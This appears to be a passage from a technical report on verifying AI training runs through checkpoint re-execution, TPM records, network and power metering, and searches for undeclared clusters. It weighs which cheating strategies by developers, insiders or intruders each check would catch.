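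Su and colleagues use a committee and assume that most of its members are honest, whereas the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues needs only one honest auditor. If the auditor's result differs from the trainer's, the two compare their Merkle trees branch by branch until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge then repeats only one segment of training. This protects an honest developer from a false accusation, but it works only if honest results match exactly.

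In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a check that keeps the weights away from the auditor. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs and commits to digests of the values that pass between groups of layers. The customer later picks a few layers and a few steps, and a protected CPU environment at the provider reruns that part of the training and reports the result. Only the checking machine needs confidential computing, so a developer could keep its A100s and add a few newer CPU servers.

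The recording made fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model 11 to 28% slower, and checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. Storage is the bigger obstacle. The smallest setup for that model needed 179 GB for every 2,048 training examples, which would come to about 87 TB for a million examples.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for governments in which the developer and the verifier agree on a neutral cluster that both trust, and inspectors run the checks there.

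Developers can also divide control among their own employees. The administrator of the 64 servers shouldn't be able to sign the list of approved files or delete stored quotes, and a second person should have to approve any change to the training image. An insider would then need an accomplice. An operator can order both employees to cooperate, so protecting against the operator would require an outsider to hold one of the keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals in which a large run can start only after every required party has signed it. On A100 servers, software would have to enforce that rule, and the operator could replace the software.

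### Network and power records

Copying a false series of checkpoints into the data center over the network would create heavy incoming traffic. If each checkpoint is 980 GB and one arrives every hour, the traffic averages 2.2 gigabits per second. 1,000 checkpoints total 980 TB, about 100 times the size of the 10 TB dataset D. An independent meter on the data center's outside connection should detect this, although the developer could reduce the traffic by compressing the data or avoid it by bringing the data in on disks.

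Network taps inside the building could provide more evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches a design in which taps save random samples of the data entering and leaving the accelerators. An auditor could then re-run a segment of run R and compare its gradients with those that servers 17 and 18 exchanged at the time. A match would connect the computation to the declared cluster, which re-execution alone can't do. Tapping the links between servers is feasible, but tapping a chip's connections to its memory or to neighbouring chips would be very difficult. Encryption can also make the tapped data hard to check, particularly with confidential computing, so a cluster without confidential computing is easier to audit in this respect.

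Power use shows whether the GPUs were busy. If an A100 draws 400 watts during training and 50 when idle, the 512 GPUs draw about 205 kilowatts during training and 26 when idle. A developer who trains X elsewhere would have to keep the declared GPUs busy with other work to hide the difference. The auditor can also add up the computation in all declared runs and check whether it accounts for the energy used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that power measurements of a whole data center become ineffective if it also hosts other work that uses a lot of power. Ruiloba Portilla writes that the relationship between computation and power is complex, so power sensors are best at revealing large violations.

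### Looking for undeclared clusters

None of these meters covers a building that the auditor doesn't know about. To find such a building, the auditor has to trace chips, money and people.

An auditor can start with purchase records. If the developer declared 512 GPUs but bought 2,000, it should be able to show where the others are and what they were used for. Rented computing doesn't appear in a hardware inventory, so the auditor should also examine cloud bills. Ruiloba Portilla describes a more thorough version, in which verifiers track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but it would be hard to apply to chips already sold.

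Inspectors can visit suspicious sites, and satellite images can help find them, but a well-disguised data center may escape both. Employees can also provide information through interviews or protected whistleblower channels. How well this works depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal they are. Financial documents can be forged, though Ruiloba Portilla notes that this is harder if employees can report it.

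These methods give less precise evidence than a digest, but they are the only ones here that could reveal an entire run the developer never mentioned.

### What researchers have tested

| Proposal | Largest model in the tests |
|---|---|
| Data-dependent order and memorization tests (Choi and colleagues) | Their own runs of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and published checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model |
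| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | Fine-tuning of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters |
| Gradient comparison by a committee (Su and colleagues) | Fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model |
| Re-execution in a protected CPU environment (Jin and colleagues) | Fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model |
| Spot-checks between scientists (*SciCheck*) | Networks with 500,000 parameters |

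None of these tests covers the full training of a large language model across many servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates proof-of-training for regulators as "requires R&D". Network checks are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later verification, but describes the design as schematic.

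Cryptographic proofs would avoid the need to trust an auditor or a chipmaker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that checkpoint replay, by comparison, offers only statistical guarantees. But proofs are still far too slow for run R. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of a 10-million-parameter network on 16 images. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about five months.

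### How a TPM record helps

Re-execution works only if the developer can't change the evidence after seeing which segments the auditor picked. The TPM record prevents this because the start statement and the quotes fix both ends of each segment before the auditor picks. The start statement can also supply the digest for the data-dependent seed.

The developer could achieve much of this more simply by sending each digest to the auditor as soon as it exists. The TPM adds a link between the digest and a particular server, with a known kernel and a log of its programs. This link helps most against an intruder or insider who might send false digests from another machine, but it adds little protection against the operator compared with emailing the digest.

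In either case, a dishonest developer can pass random checks only if it produces a new checkpoint every hour that follows from the previous one. Without a second cluster, it has almost no way to produce these checkpoints except by running the training on the declared GPUs.

### A combination for each adversary

| Adversary | Checks for run R | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Measured boot, IMA and job digests, plus a few re-run segments | A brief change to the weights in a segment that nobody repeats |
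| Insider with administrator rights | The same, plus divided rights, a verifier under someone else's control and hidden draws | The same brief change, or an insider with an accomplice |
| Operator | A verifier and job number from the auditor, re-runs on machines the auditor trusts, network and power records, inspections and purchase records | A small addition to the data, or a well-hidden second cluster |

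If the threat is an intruder, the developer can do the checking itself because it wants to know the truth. Its staff can rerun any training segment in which the weights changed suspiciously, without giving an outsider access to the data.

Against an insider, preventing tampering is more important than sampling. Checking 29 of 1,000 segments gives only a 2.9% chance of finding a single poisoned segment. Dividing rights makes it harder to poison the segment.

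Whether re-running segments would expose a lie depends on what the developer lied about. If the developer stopped training after 60% of the steps and invented the remaining checkpoints, six random checks would probably expose it. If it trained X elsewhere on D plus a large amount of undeclared text, many segments would fail when the auditor repeated them with D alone. A few hundred undeclared benchmark questions in one segment would probably go unnoticed. If the developer followed C and D exactly but used GPUs in another building, every re-run would match, and only the evidence from outside the servers could show that the record was wrong about which machines did the work.
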